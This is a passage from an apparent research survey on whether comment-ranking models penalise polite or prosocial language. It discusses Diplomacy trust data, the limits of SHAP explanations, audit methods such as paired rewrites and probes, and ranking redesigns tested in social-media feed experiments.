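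### Friendliness in a game of alliances and betrayal

*It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023) studies competition in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit secret orders to their armies and fleets, so an ally can break a promise without warning. The dataset contains about 13,000 messages, and recipients marked whether they believed each one.

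The researchers trained neural networks to detect negotiation strategies in the messages. One strategy, friendliness, covers banter, compliments, reassurance, apologies and personal information. Others include giving reasons and discussing the moves of the sender, the recipient or another player. The researchers then used a regression to relate these strategies to trust, controlling for differences between games and conversation length.

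Recipients were less likely to believe friendly messages and messages about the sender's own moves. This is the clearest support for the idea that competition penalises prosocial behaviour, but the result has at least two other explanations. The regression measures the effect of friendliness with the other strategies held fixed, and Jaidka and colleagues suggest that friendliness looks like a sensible choice without this adjustment. They also think that friendly messages and disclosures may be the least useful to the recipient. Players who used more friendliness also used much less reasoning and discussion of moves. Recipients may therefore put little trust in a friendly message because it contains little else, which is also why "Me too!" scored low with DialogRPT.

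The other explanation is that the recipients were right to be suspicious. A player planning a betrayal has a good reason to be friendly, and earlier research on Diplomacy found that sudden changes in emotional tone can precede a betrayal. If this explanation is correct, recipients reacted to what friendliness signals in this game, and the same words might increase trust between people who have no reason to deceive each other.

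The strategies also explain very little about trust. Recipients doubted only 4.3% of the messages, so always predicting trust would be right about 96% of the time, while the best model that used the strategies was right 94% of the time. That model scored at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 for finding the doubted messages. The friendliness labels contain errors too, since the network that assigned them was correct for 76% of its test sentences.

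Jaidka and colleagues used SHAP to show which words and other features help a classifier detect each strategy. Pronouns, adjectives and informal words make it more likely to label a message as friendly, while question marks make it less likely. A positive SHAP value here means that a feature pushes the classifier towards the label "friendly", not that it earns trust. The SHAP plots describe simpler logistic regressions, but the labels in the trust analysis came from the neural networks, so the plots don't explain those labels either. The finding about trust comes entirely from the later regression.

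The best predictor of winning the game combined each player's negotiation history with their position in the network of messages. It gave the winner a higher value than the loser in 79% of comparisons, against 64% for a model that used only network position. These figures don't show whether friendlier players win more often. Friendliness could reduce trust in a particular message and still help a player stay in touch with more people, which seems to be an advantage in Diplomacy.

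### The same trait under different outcomes

The table sorts the evidence by what each study measured. Where a study has no separate estimate for a prosocial trait, the table gives the nearest result.

| Outcome | Trait | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on Reddit posts | Assent and positive emotion | Slightly higher odds of a high score | Goyal and colleagues |
| Votes on Reddit posts | Toxicity | Slightly lower odds of a high score | Goyal and colleagues |
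| Votes on news comments | Positive sentiment | Fewer upvotes and even fewer downvotes | Böwing and Gildersleve |
| Selection by editors | Positive sentiment | Higher odds | Böwing and Gildersleve |
| Winning a debate | Engaging with opponents' arguments | More success | Zhang and colleagues, in the review by Zhou and colleagues |
| Trust in Diplomacy | Friendliness | Less trust | Jaidka and colleagues |
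| Winning at Diplomacy | Position in the network of messages | Helps to predict the winner | Jaidka and colleagues |

Votes and awards can favour different language, even within the same community and for the same kind of text. In 2020, Reddit users could pay to give a post an award. A more positive overall tone raised the odds of an award by 4%, a statistically significant effect, but had no significant effect on a post's score (odds ratio 0.98). Words of sadness raised the odds of "gold", a rarer paid award, by 6%. A ranker trained on awards might therefore treat emotional language more favourably than one trained on votes.

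People's opinion of a conversation can also be a poor guide to its effect on them. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Farag and colleagues (2022) in which people discussed Brexit, veganism or COVID-19 vaccination through a chat interface. A chatbot or a hidden human operator presented arguments for the opposing view. Afterwards, participants were more willing to accept that the other side had good reasons, but this change did not correlate strongly with how clear, enjoyable or persuasive they found the conversation. If votes reflect enjoyment more than influence, a comment ranker will learn little about which replies make people more open-minded.

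None of these studies varies the level of competition, so none can show that competition itself changes how people respond to warmth. An experiment could have people bargain with a stranger who follows a script, paying some for the pair's joint result and others for beating their partner. The scripted partner would send either warm or neutral messages, chosen at random. If warmth reduced trust only among people paid to win, competition would be the likely cause. To test this on a forum, researchers could show readers the same reply with and without its polite phrases, in both a debate thread and an advice thread, and compare the votes.

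## What can SHAP not show about how the model reasons?

SHAP values depend only on a model's inputs and scores, not on the steps between them, so they can't support a claim such as "the ranker treats politeness as a sign of a weak argument". Critics also argue that SHAP values are a poor guide even to how a score responds to its inputs. Replies to these critics mostly narrow what an auditor may conclude, and don't justify the stronger readings of SHAP.

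### Different computations with the same values

Suppose a ranker adds 1 point to the score of any comment that is polite and contains a thank-you. One decision tree could apply this rule by checking for politeness first and then for the thank-you, and another could check in the opposite order. A third program could look up the answer in a list of the four possible combinations. All three would give every comment the same score.

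Interventional filling uses only the scores, so the three programs have identical SHAP values. If each trait is present in half of the background comments, and the two are both present or both absent in 90% of them, each trait gets a SHAP value of +0.275 in a comment that has both.

The original version of TreeSHAP is an exception, because it follows the tree's branches when a feature is absent. It gives 0.475 to whichever trait the tree checks first and 0.075 to the other, so the value for politeness can differ more than sixfold between two trees that give every comment the same score. This difference does reflect how the trees compute the score, but the order in which a tree checks two traits is hardly a reason for the score.

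Two rankers that agree on every audited comment may disagree on a new kind of comment because they compute their scores differently, and no auditor tests every possible comment. If two rankers did agree on every possible comment, they would penalise exactly the same things and no one on the forum would notice a difference, so their inner steps would not matter to an audit of penalties alone. Those steps would still matter for claims about what a model has learned, such as *VASTU*'s claim that its classifiers learn genuine community norms.

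SHAP values can also change when the scores don't. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens under conditional filling when a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. In the debate forum example, the polite comment's SHAP values were −0.0875 for "polite" and −0.1875 for "debate". If the auditor adds a second column that repeats the politeness label but keeps the same ranker, the two politeness columns together get −0.067 and "debate" gets −0.208 for the same comment.

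Interventional filling avoids this problem when the model ignores the copy, but it runs the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between methods a "catch-22". Chen and colleagues answer that the choice should depend on the purpose of the audit. That settles which method suits a question about penalties, but interventional filling still relies on impossible inputs.

### Why one value can't show a direction

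Kumar and colleagues also give an example with a single feature, which rules out correlations and interactions as the cause. The score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the background data, so the mean score is 0. An item with x = 1 scores 2, so its SHAP value is +2. A score of 2 is the highest the model can give, so any change in x would lower it. If x measures politeness, a writer might wrongly take the +2 as a reason to be more polite.

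Their other example is a model that multiplies independent features that average zero. Suppose there are two such features, and a comment has the values 0.1 and 5. The score is 0.5, and SHAP attributes +0.25 to each feature. Adding 0.1 to the first feature would double the score to 1, while adding 0.1 to the second would raise it only to 0.51.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises such examples. Its result covers SHAP and any other method with two properties. First, the values add up to the score minus the background mean. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's value depends only on that feature's function.

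The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the item's value, and that some of the background data lies outside the small range the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any of a large family of functions, including ones built from straight pieces that can take any shape near the item. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition on the model.

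Suppose an auditor uses a rule to decide from SHAP values whether more politeness would raise or lower a comment's score. Let a be the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models in which politeness raises the score, and b its lowest chance across all models in which politeness lowers it. By the theorem, a + b can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

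A small case shows why. Every comment in the background has a politeness score of 0.2, and the auditor explains a comment at 0.8.

| Politeness | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (the comment) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 (a politer version) | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Politeness has a SHAP value of +0.10 in both rankers, but making the item politer raises its score in one and lowers it in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the item and any SHAP value, the model family contains a model with both, because one can adjust the scores far from the item until the background mean gives the chosen SHAP value.

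They also consider a simple family of models, with scores such as ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a bell curve around zero. They report that the SHAP value's sign differs from the direction of the effect in more than a quarter of these models. This seems to require that x average zero in the background data, although their statement of the result doesn't include that condition. If every background item had x = 0.8, which the stated conditions allow, the signs would differ in only about 2% of the models.

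### How far the theorem applies to an audit

The theorem applies to the explanation of a single item, but auditors usually have explanations for thousands. In a ranker with only one feature, the SHAP value at each level of politeness is the score minus a constant, so a dependence plot would trace the whole curve and show that ranker B's score starts to fall after politeness passes 0.8. Dependence plots are less reliable when features interact. The plot for advice forums, for example, sloped the wrong way when 90% of the background comments came from debate forums.

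Another reply is that the theorem considers the worst models in a large family, whereas training may produce much better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out, and that attribution methods recover the behaviour of linear models, so they ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks, took 20 test items, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the score changed. SHAP performed close to chance in almost all of the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the item, such as its slope, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though no method did well on images.

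The test of direction is a little unfair to SHAP because it treats a SHAP value above some threshold as a sign that raising the feature will raise the score. As the linear example showed, that reading fails even for a model that simply rewards politeness, since every comment of below-average politeness gets a negative value. An auditor who also checked whether the comment was above or below average might do better. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues chose this reading because published work uses it, and *VASTU* interprets its averages the same way.

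Boosted trees don't quite fit the theorem's second assumption, because their scores change in steps rather than along sloping lines. The more recent *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) does cover trees. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, which usually limit how complicated the model may be. A single shallow tree is easier to identify than the long sum of trees in a boosted classifier.

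### Credit for a feature that can't change the answer

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, explain a prediction differently, by finding the smallest sets of features that guarantee it whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their three-feature example can be adapted to forum comments. Suppose a classifier labels a comment "high" if it is in a debate forum and cites evidence, or if it is in an advice forum and is polite. A polite comment in a debate forum without evidence is labelled "low", and its politeness has no effect on that label. But if all eight combinations of the features are equally common, the SHAP values are −0.25 for the forum, −0.375 for the missing evidence and +0.125 for politeness. An auditor could easily take the +0.125 to mean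 that the classifier rewards politeness in debate forums, when it ignores politeness there.

The +0.125 comes from the advice comments in the background, where politeness decides the label. With only debate comments in the background, politeness gets zero. A defender of SHAP can therefore answer that the value correctly explains why this comment's output differs from the average over both forums, and that Huang and Marques-Silva are asking a different question. Their notion of relevance also has a drawback, because it doesn't measure how much a feature matters. A feature counts as fully relevant even if it matters only when the other features take values that hardly ever occur.

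*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to objections that earlier work had tested only yes-or-no classifiers and used only one definition of Shapley values, and it repeats the original conclusion. These papers establish that a great many possible functions have misleading Shapley values. They do not establish how often a ranker trained on real votes is one of those functions, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

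*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to coalitions that an explanation should not consider. One remedy in this spirit keeps Shapley's formula but changes the payoff to 1 if a coalition's features guarantee the label and 0 if they don't. In the forum example, the forum and the missing evidence then get 0.5 each and politeness gets 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a redefinition that avoids the known counterexamples. But *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still treats SHAP as a prime example of a method without rigour and favours explanations based on logic.

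Like RankingSHAP, a payoff based on guarantees can't show whether politeness helped or hurt. Adding a feature to a coalition can never undo a guarantee, so no feature's value is ever negative. This payoff also needs a definite label, but a ranker's score is a number, so the auditor would first have to decide how small a change in the score counts as no change.

### Models built to look harmless

A developer can also produce misleading SHAP values deliberately to hide what a model does. Interventional filling combines features from different items, and many of these combinations look nothing like real data. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) used this to build models that discriminate on a protected trait when the input is realistic, but behave fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The explanation draws heavily on the artificial inputs, so it makes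 the model look fair.

The natural defence is to fill in absent features with realistic values, which makes audit inputs hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues have developed such methods. They require a second model of how the features vary together, and errors in that model may leave gaps in the defence. These methods also bring back the problem with conditional filling, which gives credit to features the ranking model doesn't use.

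Realistic filling also wouldn't stop some kinds of deception, such as the misleading age ranges that Hwang and colleagues tested. An auditor who can run the ranker on real comments and natural edits of them is much harder to fool in either way.

There is no reason to suspect deliberate distortion like this in academic audits of Reddit comments. But ordinary training doesn't control how a ranker scores impossible inputs, so a milder version can arise unintentionally.

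### A SHAP value is not an effect on readers

Even a correct account of how a model scored a comment wouldn't explain why readers approved of it. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* illustrates this well because the outcome in its hotel-review study is a human decision.

In each round of the game, one player saw seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and sent one of them to a partner. The partner saw only the text, and chose between the hotel, which could bring a gain or a loss, and staying at home, which paid nothing. Each pair played ten rounds. The researchers then trained tree-based models to predict from a review's traits how likely its readers were to choose the hotel, and ranked the traits by their average SHAP values (presumably ignoring the signs). The top four were

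- strongly positive words,
- a statement in the "negative" part of the review that there was nothing negative to report,
- details about the room in the negative part, and
- moderately negative words.

A guest who writes the "nothing negative" statement, the second trait, probably had a very good stay and may have filled the rest of the review with convincing praise. A model can then use the statement to predict the reader's choice even if only the praise persuaded the reader. Adding the statement to a dull review might not change anyone's choice.

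Senders chose which reviews to send, and partners' decisions depended partly on how the previous round had gone. The text a partner saw may therefore be correlated with the sender's strategy and the trust between the two players. Sending randomly chosen reviews, with and without the statement, would remove both problems.

In a follow-up test, the researchers found that the top traits were more useful for prediction than randomly chosen ones. A trait that merely accompanies good praise would also pass this test, so their warning that unknown traits may explain the persuasion still applies.

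### A language model's stated reasons

One possible way around these problems is to ask a language model to explain its own judgement. Goyal and colleagues tried this in *VASTU* by having GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model, predict whether comments were highly rated. One version of the instructions told it to reason in steps by identifying the community's values, assessing the comment and then deciding.

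The researchers read 150 of the model's mistakes, ten from each subreddit. Two researchers independently labelled the justifications in the first 50 and agreed on a set of codes, and one then coded the rest. They identified six types of failure.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong community norm | GPT-4o misjudges what the subreddit rewards, including its jargon | Rejects popular comments |
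| "More effort is better" | It treats short or punchy comments as poor | Rejects popular comments |
| Missing thread context | It finds a reply unclear without the text it responds to | Rejects popular comments |
| Wrong standard of evidence | It demands too much evidence or too little | Both kinds of error |
| Humour and sarcasm | It takes jokes literally or dismisses them | Both kinds of error |
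| Profanity penalty | It marks down swearing that the community accepts | Rejects popular comments |

Goyal and colleagues count the preference for effort and the dislike of profanity among the most common types. None of the six is about politeness itself, but the last suggests that GPT-4o gives decorum more weight than these voters did.

Goyal and colleagues contrast the SHAP results with GPT-4o's justifications and conclude that the two complement each other. The boosted trees depend on measurable proxies, such as the share of questions or of first-person pronouns, and the effects of these proxies seem to differ by community. GPT-4o's justifications cite general ideas of quality, such as being constructive, on topic or based on evidence, which it applies in much the same way across communities.

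The two kinds of explanation can't be compared cleanly, because the SHAP values describe boosted trees on all the test comments, while the stated reasons come from GPT-4o and only from cases it got wrong. GPT-4o may have used the same general ideas to reach the right answer in other cases. The explanations also differ partly because SHAP can only distribute credit among the features the researchers chose to measure, whereas a chatbot can mention anything.

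Neither SHAP values nor the model's stated reasons are a record of its computation. A separate program calculates SHAP values from the model's scores. The language model generates its stated reasons as text, and although reasoning written before the answer may influence it, the answer can also depend on things the text never mentions. In *VASTU*, writing out the steps didn't help GPT-4o tell popular comments from unpopular ones (its AUROC was 0.56 with the steps and 0.58 without). Prompts that asked for reasoning or supplied a list of human values did make the chatbots less strict, cutting the share of popular comments they rejected by nearly 30 percentage points. The stated reasons therefore seem to have more to do with the model's threshold for accepting comments than with how it ranks them.

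Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If GPT-4o labels a comment unprofessional and gives a swear word as the reason, the researchers can replace the word with a milder one and run the prompt again. If the label stays the same, the swearing alone did not determine it.

### Paired rewrites

An auditor can test a claimed penalty on politeness in the same way, by defining exactly what they want to know and then running the model on altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They prove that this works for models whose scores can't change too steeply. Suppose the score can change by no more than the feature does, and the auditor wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the score when one feature varies by up to 5%. By their formula, five random trials would detect it with a probability of about 92%, and would never report a change that isn't there. The number of trials needed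 rises quickly if several features have to change together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

This guarantee doesn't cover boosted trees, because their scores can jump suddenly. But as the politeness input varies, the score can change only at the cut-off points the trees use for politeness. An auditor can therefore find the exact effect of that input on any one comment by listing these points and trying one value in each gap between them.

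Rewording a comment changes many of the model's inputs at once. To measure the effect of politer wording, the auditor needs pairs of comments that make the same point with and without it, and must recompute every feature for both versions before scoring them. People who don't know the purpose of the study should confirm that the versions differ in politeness but not in content.

Rewriting can change a score for reasons unrelated to politeness, so the auditor also needs neutral paraphrases as a control. If polite rewrites lower the score by 0.04 on average and neutral ones by 0.03, only 0.01 of the fall is due to politeness. With 200 pairs whose score changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of each average is about 0.007, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to trust.

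Paired rewrites are the most direct evidence that a ranker penalises polite wording in a given forum. They can't show that the forum's voters also penalise it, because testing that would require showing both versions to readers.

### Retraining without the feature

Goyal and colleagues ran a test close to retraining without the prosociality scores. They trained models on the embeddings alone, then added the prosociality scores (six in this test, including gratitude and laughter), toxicity, the surface features and finally the LIWC categories. The LIWC categories raised AUROC the most, by 0.01, so the prosociality scores raised it by at most 0.01.

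This 2026 result is in tension with the same paper's SHAP analysis, in which prosocial language is the strongest predictor of approval in advice communities, but it doesn't strictly contradict it. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the model's output, while retraining measures how much the feature adds to the others. If the embeddings capture most of a comment's tone, a model can use the prosociality scores heavily and still lose little without them. The gain from these scores might also be larger in advice communities than on average. Overall, though, they add little new information about votes, so their signs are a weak basis for a theory of what communities value.

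A feature with SHAP values of zero can also affect the output, as in an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025).

Retraining does not show the direction of an effect. It also produces a new model that may rely on related features instead, so the results are better evidence about the information in the data than about the original ranker.

### Planting an effect of known size

An auditor can also test the audit itself, as Heuss et al. and Hu et al. did by applying their methods to artificial data whose rules they had written. For a forum, a researcher could add a made-up trait to real comments and alter some of the labels so that, in gaming communities only, the trait lowers the chance of a "high" rating by a chosen amount. The researcher could then train the ranker on the result and check whether SHAP shows a penalty of about that size only in those communities.

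The most useful version for *VASTU* would plant a trait that raises the chance of approval equally everywhere but is less common in gaming comments than in others. If the trait's average SHAP value in gaming were then negative, the analysis would show a penalty that the researchers know isn't there. Adding a column of random numbers would also help, because its SHAP values show how large a value can get by chance.

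An auditor can test how far to trust SHAP on this kind of data by planting a known effect and checking whether SHAP finds it. This test doesn't show whether the real politeness effect exists, and SHAP may find a simple planted effect and still miss one that depends on sarcasm or on the rest of the thread.

### Looking inside the model

Only tests of the model's internal workings give direct evidence of how it reaches a score. For boosted trees, this partly means reading the trees themselves. A program can list every split on politeness and the splits that come before it, but the number of trees makes the list hard to summarise.

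For a neural network, researchers can record its internal numbers for many comments and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict politeness from them. If the probe succeeds, the network contains information about politeness, but it may not use that information for the score. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the internal numbers in the direction the probe found and see whether the score changes. If strengthening the politeness signal lowers the score, and changes of the same size in other directions don't, there is good evidence that the network uses politeness, or something closely tied to it, to lower the score. A probe trained on politeness scores could easily have picked up formality or length.

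Tests like these would be especially useful for *VASTU*'s best model, a neural network called ModernBERT. Its community-specific versions reached an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the boosted trees that Goyal and colleagues explained with SHAP. A forum that wanted the most accurate ranker would choose the neural network, but the SHAP values for the trees don't show whether the network treats polite comments the same way.

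## What can a designer do when a prosocial feature lowers the ranking?

Suppose paired rewrites have confirmed that a forum's ranker gives a comment a lower score when it makes the same point more politely. The designer may leave the ranker alone, because it may be predicting votes correctly. Otherwise, they can change the model's inputs, train it on a different outcome, add a second term to the score, or let moderators or users decide how to use the prediction.

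### Keeping the penalty

The main reason to keep the penalty is that forum members may prefer blunt comments. Bao and colleagues note that politeness may seem out of place in sports and gaming communities, where joking is normal, and that members there may not consider it prosocial. A designer who overrides the votes could be imposing someone else's manners on members. Moderators who want to know how members will receive a comment also need a forecast that includes the penalty.

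A ranker influences the votes it predicts, because it determines which comments people see. If blunt comments are ranked at the top, they will collect more votes, and a model retrained on those votes may keep penalising prosocial language even after members' tastes have changed.

Some evidence suggests that a ranking can also affect its readers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. The experiment didn't test politeness, but it weakens the argument that leaving a ranker alone is neutral.

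### Why deleting the feature may fail

A designer can delete the politeness score and retrain the model, but this may achieve little if the sentence embeddings contain the same information.

Suppose a ranker penalises polite comments by 0.3. Half of the comments are polite, half are "warm" as measured by a direction in the embeddings, and the two labels match for 90% of comments. Then 90% of warm comments are polite, compared with 10% of the others, so a ranker retrained without the politeness score can learn a penalty on warmth of 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24. That is four-fifths of the original penalty, and it also affects comments that sound warm without being polite.

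The designer could instead keep the old model and give every comment the same politeness score. That would remove the model's response to this input, but not any penalty it already applies through the embeddings. The designer can check how much information about politeness remains by trying to predict it from the other inputs. In *VASTU*, the prosociality scores added very little to the embeddings, so deleting them would probably not change the ranking much.

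### A separate model for each community

*VASTU* recommends training a separate model for each community, which at least stops one community's taste from affecting another's ranking. In the invented ranker, politeness lowers the score by 0.3 in debate forums and raises it by 0.2 in advice forums. A pooled linear model that ignored the type of forum would learn the average effect, −0.05, and so slightly penalise polite advice. Separate models would fix this, but they would penalise polite comments in debate forums by the full 0.3 instead of 0.05.

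In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used this approach for the Positive Queue, a browser extension that helps Reddit moderators find contributions worth encouraging. For each of three subreddits, they trained one boosted-tree model on posts and another on comments to distinguish the top quarter by score from the bottom half. The inputs included a politeness score as well as word counts, sentiment, toxicity and all 384 numbers of a sentence embedding.

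The mean AUROC was 0.752 for posts and 0.603 for comments, so given one high and one low comment, the models ranked them in the wrong order about 40% of the time. A lack of data doesn't seem to explain the poor result for comments, since the subreddit with 79,812 comments had the lowest AUROC, 0.584, and the one with 10,152 had the highest, 0.616. The mean accuracy for comments was 73.6%, but a model that always predicted "low" would be right about two-thirds of the time because the low class is about twice as large as the high one.

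### What five moderators did with the predictions

Lambert and colleagues contacted 49 moderation teams and recruited five moderators, four of whom had six to 14 years of experience. Each spent an hour with a copy of 105 posts from a subreddit they moderated. Their task was to find and reward two posts and two comments that they wanted to see more of. The extension gave each item one of five labels based on its predicted approval, from "Highly desirable" for the top fifth to "Highly undesirable" for the bottom fifth.

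Four of the moderators used the predictions to sort or filter the items, but chose mainly by the content, the author's history and their own judgement. Of the 13 posts they considered worth rewarding, four were labelled "Undesirable" or "Highly undesirable", as were about 30% of the comments they chose. These two labels cover the bottom 40% of predictions, so a random choice of 13 posts would include about five with these labels. The study gives little evidence that predicted approval matches what moderators value, though 13 posts are too few to show that it doesn't.

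Two moderators suggested looking for posts with high predicted approval but few votes, which might be good contributions that readers had missed. This wouldn't help a supportive comment that the model penalises, because its predicted approval would be low. Two moderators also wanted to see the least desirable posts first, to help them find ones to remove. If the ranker penalises politeness, that list could make moderators suspicious of polite posts.

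Lambert and colleagues now describe the labels as a limitation of their design. A moderator may take "Highly undesirable" as a judgement of a post's quality, when the model only forecasts the votes it will get. The researchers recommend wording such as "likely to be well received". Basing the labels on percentiles makes the problem worse, because some posts get the worst label even if every post in the community is good.

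If the decision is left to moderators, they can recognise a good comment despite a low prediction. But this takes up volunteers' time, and one of the five moderators doubted that it should be an explicit part of their job. Another said that members of their community didn't want to hear what "the cops of the subreddit" thought was good. The moderators also tended to accept predictions they agreed with and blame the model for the rest, so they may not notice when their own preferences differ from the community's.

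### Training on a different outcome

Some moderators proposed training the model on their own awards and moderation records. Lambert and colleagues suggest keeping predictions from this data separate from predicted approval, which would let a designer see where moderators and voters disagree. Collecting enough labels would be difficult, since the five moderators rewarded only 23 posts and comments between them. Removal records are more plentiful, but they mostly show which comments break the rules, not which ones deserve a high rank.

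The label could also be how well the conversation after a comment turned out. Bao and colleagues combined their measures of prosocial outcomes into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. The combined number captured 57.4% of the variation. Its agreement with human judgements of finished conversations was 0.63 on the researchers' scale from −1 to 1, slightly better than that of any single measure.

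They trained models to forecast this number from a post and the first comment of a conversation. They then fine-tuned a neural network on human judgements and tested whether it could pick which of two comments on the same post would lead to the more prosocial conversation. The network picked correctly for 57.8% of the pairs, compared with 56.3% for people. Picking the comment whose conversation actually had the higher number would have been correct for 86.5%, but nobody could know that number in advance.

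Bao and colleagues report that the network improved on people by 24%, but this figure compares their margins above the 50% expected from guessing (7.8 points against 6.3). The network's lead of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, because the test set was a tenth of 3,388 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.7 points. r/changemyview and r/PoliticalDiscussion were among the subreddits where forecasts of the outcome number had the largest errors, so the method may work worst in the debate communities where a designer would most want it.

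Many of the measures in the outcome number are counts over all the replies, so a long conversation can score highly just because it is long. A ranker trained on this number might favour comments that provoke many replies.

### Approval from opposed groups

A designer can also keep using votes but give more weight to approval from people who usually disagree. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe two ways to do this. The simpler one, max-min agreement, ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least:

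a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) over all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. In an invented forum, 80% of the voters belong to one group and 20% to another.

| Comment | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Approval among all voters | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combative | 90% | 20% | 76% | 20% |
| Conciliatory | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55% |

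Ordinary voting puts the combative comment first, while max-min agreement puts the conciliatory one first.

The other method comes from Community Notes, the feature on X that adds readers' corrections to posts. It predicts person p's vote on statement s, where 1 means agreement and −1 disagreement, as

v(s, p) ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

The number μ is the general tendency to agree, and iₚ is this person's own tendency. The factors fₚ and fₛ place the person and the statement along the main line of disagreement, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The term iₛ is the statement's remaining approval after allowing for sides, so a high iₛ marks a statement that appeals to people on both sides. A program estimates all these numbers from the votes, so nobody has to declare which group they belong to.

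Konya and colleagues used both methods in a dialogue among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. A language model condensed the statements with broad support, human experts reviewed the results, and the participants voted on them. The final statements had at least 84% agreement on every side. This is impressive during a war, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the study had no comparison group without the ranking. Konya and colleagues call it a case study, not research.

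This approach would help a forum with a politeness penalty if the penalty came mostly from one group's votes. If both groups vote polite comments down, those comments will rank low under either formula.

### Adding a term for prosocial value

The most direct way to counter a penalty is to add a separate term to the ranking score:

ranking score = predicted approval + w · prosociality

In the debate forum, the supportive comment has a predicted approval of 0.2 and the combative one 0.5. If their prosociality scores are 1 and 0, any weight w above 0.3 on prosociality ranks the supportive comment first. With w = 0.4, the supportive comment gets 0.6 and the combative one stays at 0.5.

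Suppose predicted approval is the chance that a reader upvotes a comment, and that it is 0.5 for the combative comment and 0.2 for the supportive one. If 100 people read the top comment and only 50 read the second, putting the combative comment first gives an expected 100 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.2 = 60 upvotes. Putting the supportive comment first gives 100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.5 = 45, a quarter fewer. If the two predictions differed by only 0.02, the swap would reduce the expected total by one upvote.

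The weight w also limits how much predicted approval the designer can give up for prosociality. When prosociality runs from 0 to 1, the term can't reverse the order of two comments whose predicted approvals differ by more than w. A small weight can therefore only reorder comments with similar predicted approval.

A single weight may be wrong for other communities, though. In the advice forum, an impolite comment with evidence scores 0.5 and a polite one without evidence scores 0.4. Adding 0.4 for politeness raises the polite comment to 0.8, so it now ranks above the one with evidence. The designer could set a weight for each community, or add the politeness bonus only where tests have found a penalty for politeness.

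The added term keeps the forecast of votes separate from the designer's values, so people can see how much weight those values get and argue about it. But it rewards any reply the prosociality scorer rates highly, including those it rates wrongly. Average politeness was a poor guide to human judgement in Bao and colleagues' tests, so a scorer for informative or constructive replies may be a better choice.

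### Experiments on real feeds

In field experiments on social media, researchers have changed the ranking and measured the effect on readers' political attitudes and time spent on the platform. These experiments don't measure how a ranking treats polite comments, but they give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of changing it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the United States during the 2024 election campaign. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, distrust and support for political violence. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another.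 Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged.

Participants who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice these estimates. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), also reports shifts of more than two degrees in both directions.

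Engagement did not change significantly, but the reranking may still have reduced it. People who saw fewer flagged posts marked 4.15% of posts as favourites, compared with 4.96% in their control group. That is about a sixth less, and the study was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

A larger experiment lasted six months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers:

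- Uprank Bridging reordered items by scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
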